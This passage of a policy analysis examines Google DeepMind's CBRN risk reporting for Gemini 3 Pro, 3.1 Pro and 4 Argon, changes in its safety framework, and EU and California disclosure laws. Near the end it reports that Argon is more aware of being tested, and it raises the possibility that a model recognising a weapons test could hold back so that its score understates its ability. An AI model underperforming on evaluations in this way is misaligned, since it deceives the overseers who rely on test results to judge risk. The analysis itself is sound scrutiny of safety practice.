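Contracts may prevent Google from naming its testers, or weapons specialists may not want the attention. Neither reason applies to every tester, because Google named three of them to TIME in August 2025. The Gemini 3 Pro report also names Panoplia, which tested an older model, but not the groups that tested the new one. Google makes the strong claim that the testers' evaluations "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and mitigating risk, but readers can't ask unnamed testers whether they agree.

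### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google went back to a single document for its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has a results table at the end and refers readers to the November report for details of the tests and safeguards. That report covers the older model, so it has no results for the new one. Mowshowitz called the card "thin" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

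Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, concentrating on its Deep Think mode, and found the model below the CBRN alert threshold. But Google's description of the answers had become more worrying. In November, it said Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable information". Three months later, it said Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information". The newer model stayed below the threshold because it still failed to offer novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. Google doesn't say how much further the answers would have to improve to reach the threshold.

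The card gives a paragraph of judgement on CBRN but no score. In the same table, Google DeepMind reports that the model averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that it cut the running time of one program from 300 seconds to 47. The card also does not mention outside testing.

Google DeepMind promises "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports, according to a July 2026 copy of its *Frontier safety* page, but the page lists only one report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

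### Version 3.1 and the lower tier

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026. The main addition for CBRN is a tracked capability level (TCL), which sits below the CCL. A model reaches the TCL if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google does not specify how many deaths or how much damage would separate significant from severe harm. The TCL would presumably cover help with many chemical or radiological attacks, which tend to do less damage than a contagious pathogen could.

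Google applies lighter rules to a model at the TCL. Google has to develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and a governance body has to accept that risk before release, but Google does not have to write a safety case. The framework recommends no particular security level. These rules still go further than version 3.0, under which Google could treat a model just below the CCL as acceptable without any special safeguards.

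Google also changed how it describes its alert thresholds. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card put them "significantly below the actual CCLs", while the glossary of version 3.1 puts them "marginally earlier than our CCLs". The difference could be careless drafting, but if both phrases are meant literally, the safety buffer has shrunk and Google would have to test more often to get the same warning. Version 3.1 also allows Google to respond to an alert by updating the threshold, if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. A company could use that rule to correct a threshold it had set too low or to dismiss a warning it should have acted on, and outsiders couldn't tell which because Google doesn't publish the thresholds.

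Version 3.1 clarifies that an alert threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so the CBRN alert need not depend on a score.

The recommended protection against theft at the CBRN level rises from RAND level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. The new level is closer to the level 3 that Stein-Perlman had wanted for Deep Think.

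The change log also lists a description of Google's governance structure. The description is one paragraph long and names no committees, whereas version 2.0 named three.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the next major model on 30 September 2026 and described it as "rolling out soon". The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported that Google gave it first to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, with paying developers and subscribers to follow. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. In 2025, Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it to the public.

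Version 3.1 allows this kind of staged release. Google can also skip the capability assessment for a release to a small group of trusted testers if a governance body accepts the risk. There is no sign that it did so for Argon.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October 2026, has about 12 pages on CBRN, with separate assessments against the CCL and the TCL. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in a blog post on 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

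*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes at length from the executive summary, in which Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information risks. This is clearer than the Deep Think finding about the type of weapon, but less clear about how close the model is to the level. The formal label in November 2025 was "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and "approaching" a level is less than being at it. Google might mean that Argon has reached the alert threshold, or that it may have reached the CCL itself. A safety case is compulsory only for a model that has reached the CCL.

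The finding still matters somewhat because Google can't attribute it to the older, capability-focused approach it used for Deep Think. Google had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold in February, so the change took about eight months.

Google also says more about the safeguards. An eight-page chapter on misuse safeguards has one section on how well they cover CBRN requests and another on how well they resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological harm. The earlier Gemini documents have no counterpart to either section. According to thezvi, the tools listed in the report include several kinds of classifier, probes, fixed text-matching rules and monitors of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google had not said whether it used classifiers for Deep Think.

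Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but was frustrated by much of its content. He thought Google often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he couldn't interpret. He wrote that Google kept its account of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He also accused Google of spin for comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. A red-team result that "satisfied required launch thresholds" did not reassure him, because that wording doesn't specify the thresholds.

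More broadly, he worries that all the large developers now reach their verdicts by running many tests and then judging the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the practical decisions at the three leading laboratories reasonable so far. Google's CBRN verdicts on Gemini have been overall judgements of this kind since the 2.5 models, and Google openly described its November 2025 decision as "holistic" and "expert-led".

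According to thezvi, Argon is also much more aware than earlier models that it is being tested, and the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. If a model recognises a weapons question as a test and holds back, its score understates what it can do. Google DeepMind devotes a section of the CBRN chapter to this problem.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its promises to publish were voluntary. Since 2 August 2025, the day after the Deep Think release, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Google signed the code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply.

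Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models, including its risk assessment and safeguards. It has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore have much more information about Gemini than Google has published.

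California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card can serve as the report, and the company may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger public safety.

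The law sets the deadline that the pledges of 2023 and 2024 lacked. A three-week gap like the one after the Gemini 2.5 Pro release would now be very hard to defend. A company might still call a release experimental, because the law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. That exception would hardly cover a release to the general public.

Neither text requires Google to name its testers, publish error rates for its safeguards or compare its models with human experts. Outside readers complained most about these gaps.

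The European rules seem to have changed Google's ordinary model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) announces more information than earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind lists "model dependencies" and tells "downstream providers" that the model needs no particular hardware or software. The code of practice's documentation form includes these same items. Version 3.0 of the framework also contains several of the code's terms, such as "systemic risk" and "post-market monitoring".

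The laws' influence on the publication of CBRN results is much less certain. Google had published CBRN verdicts on two models before either law applied, and the law doesn't explain why it published 217 pages when a summary would have been enough. In a passage of the Argon report quoted by thezvi, Google says it "chose to expand" its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and the risks call for more transparency. Version 3.1 of the framework refers to SB 53 only through a link to Anthropic's compliance document.

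Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card after SB 53 took effect but did not state in it whether outside evaluators tested the model. If Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model, the law requires a summary of outside evaluators' involvement. Google could argue that the card meets this requirement by referring to the November report, which does describe outside testing, but that testing was of Gemini 3 Pro.
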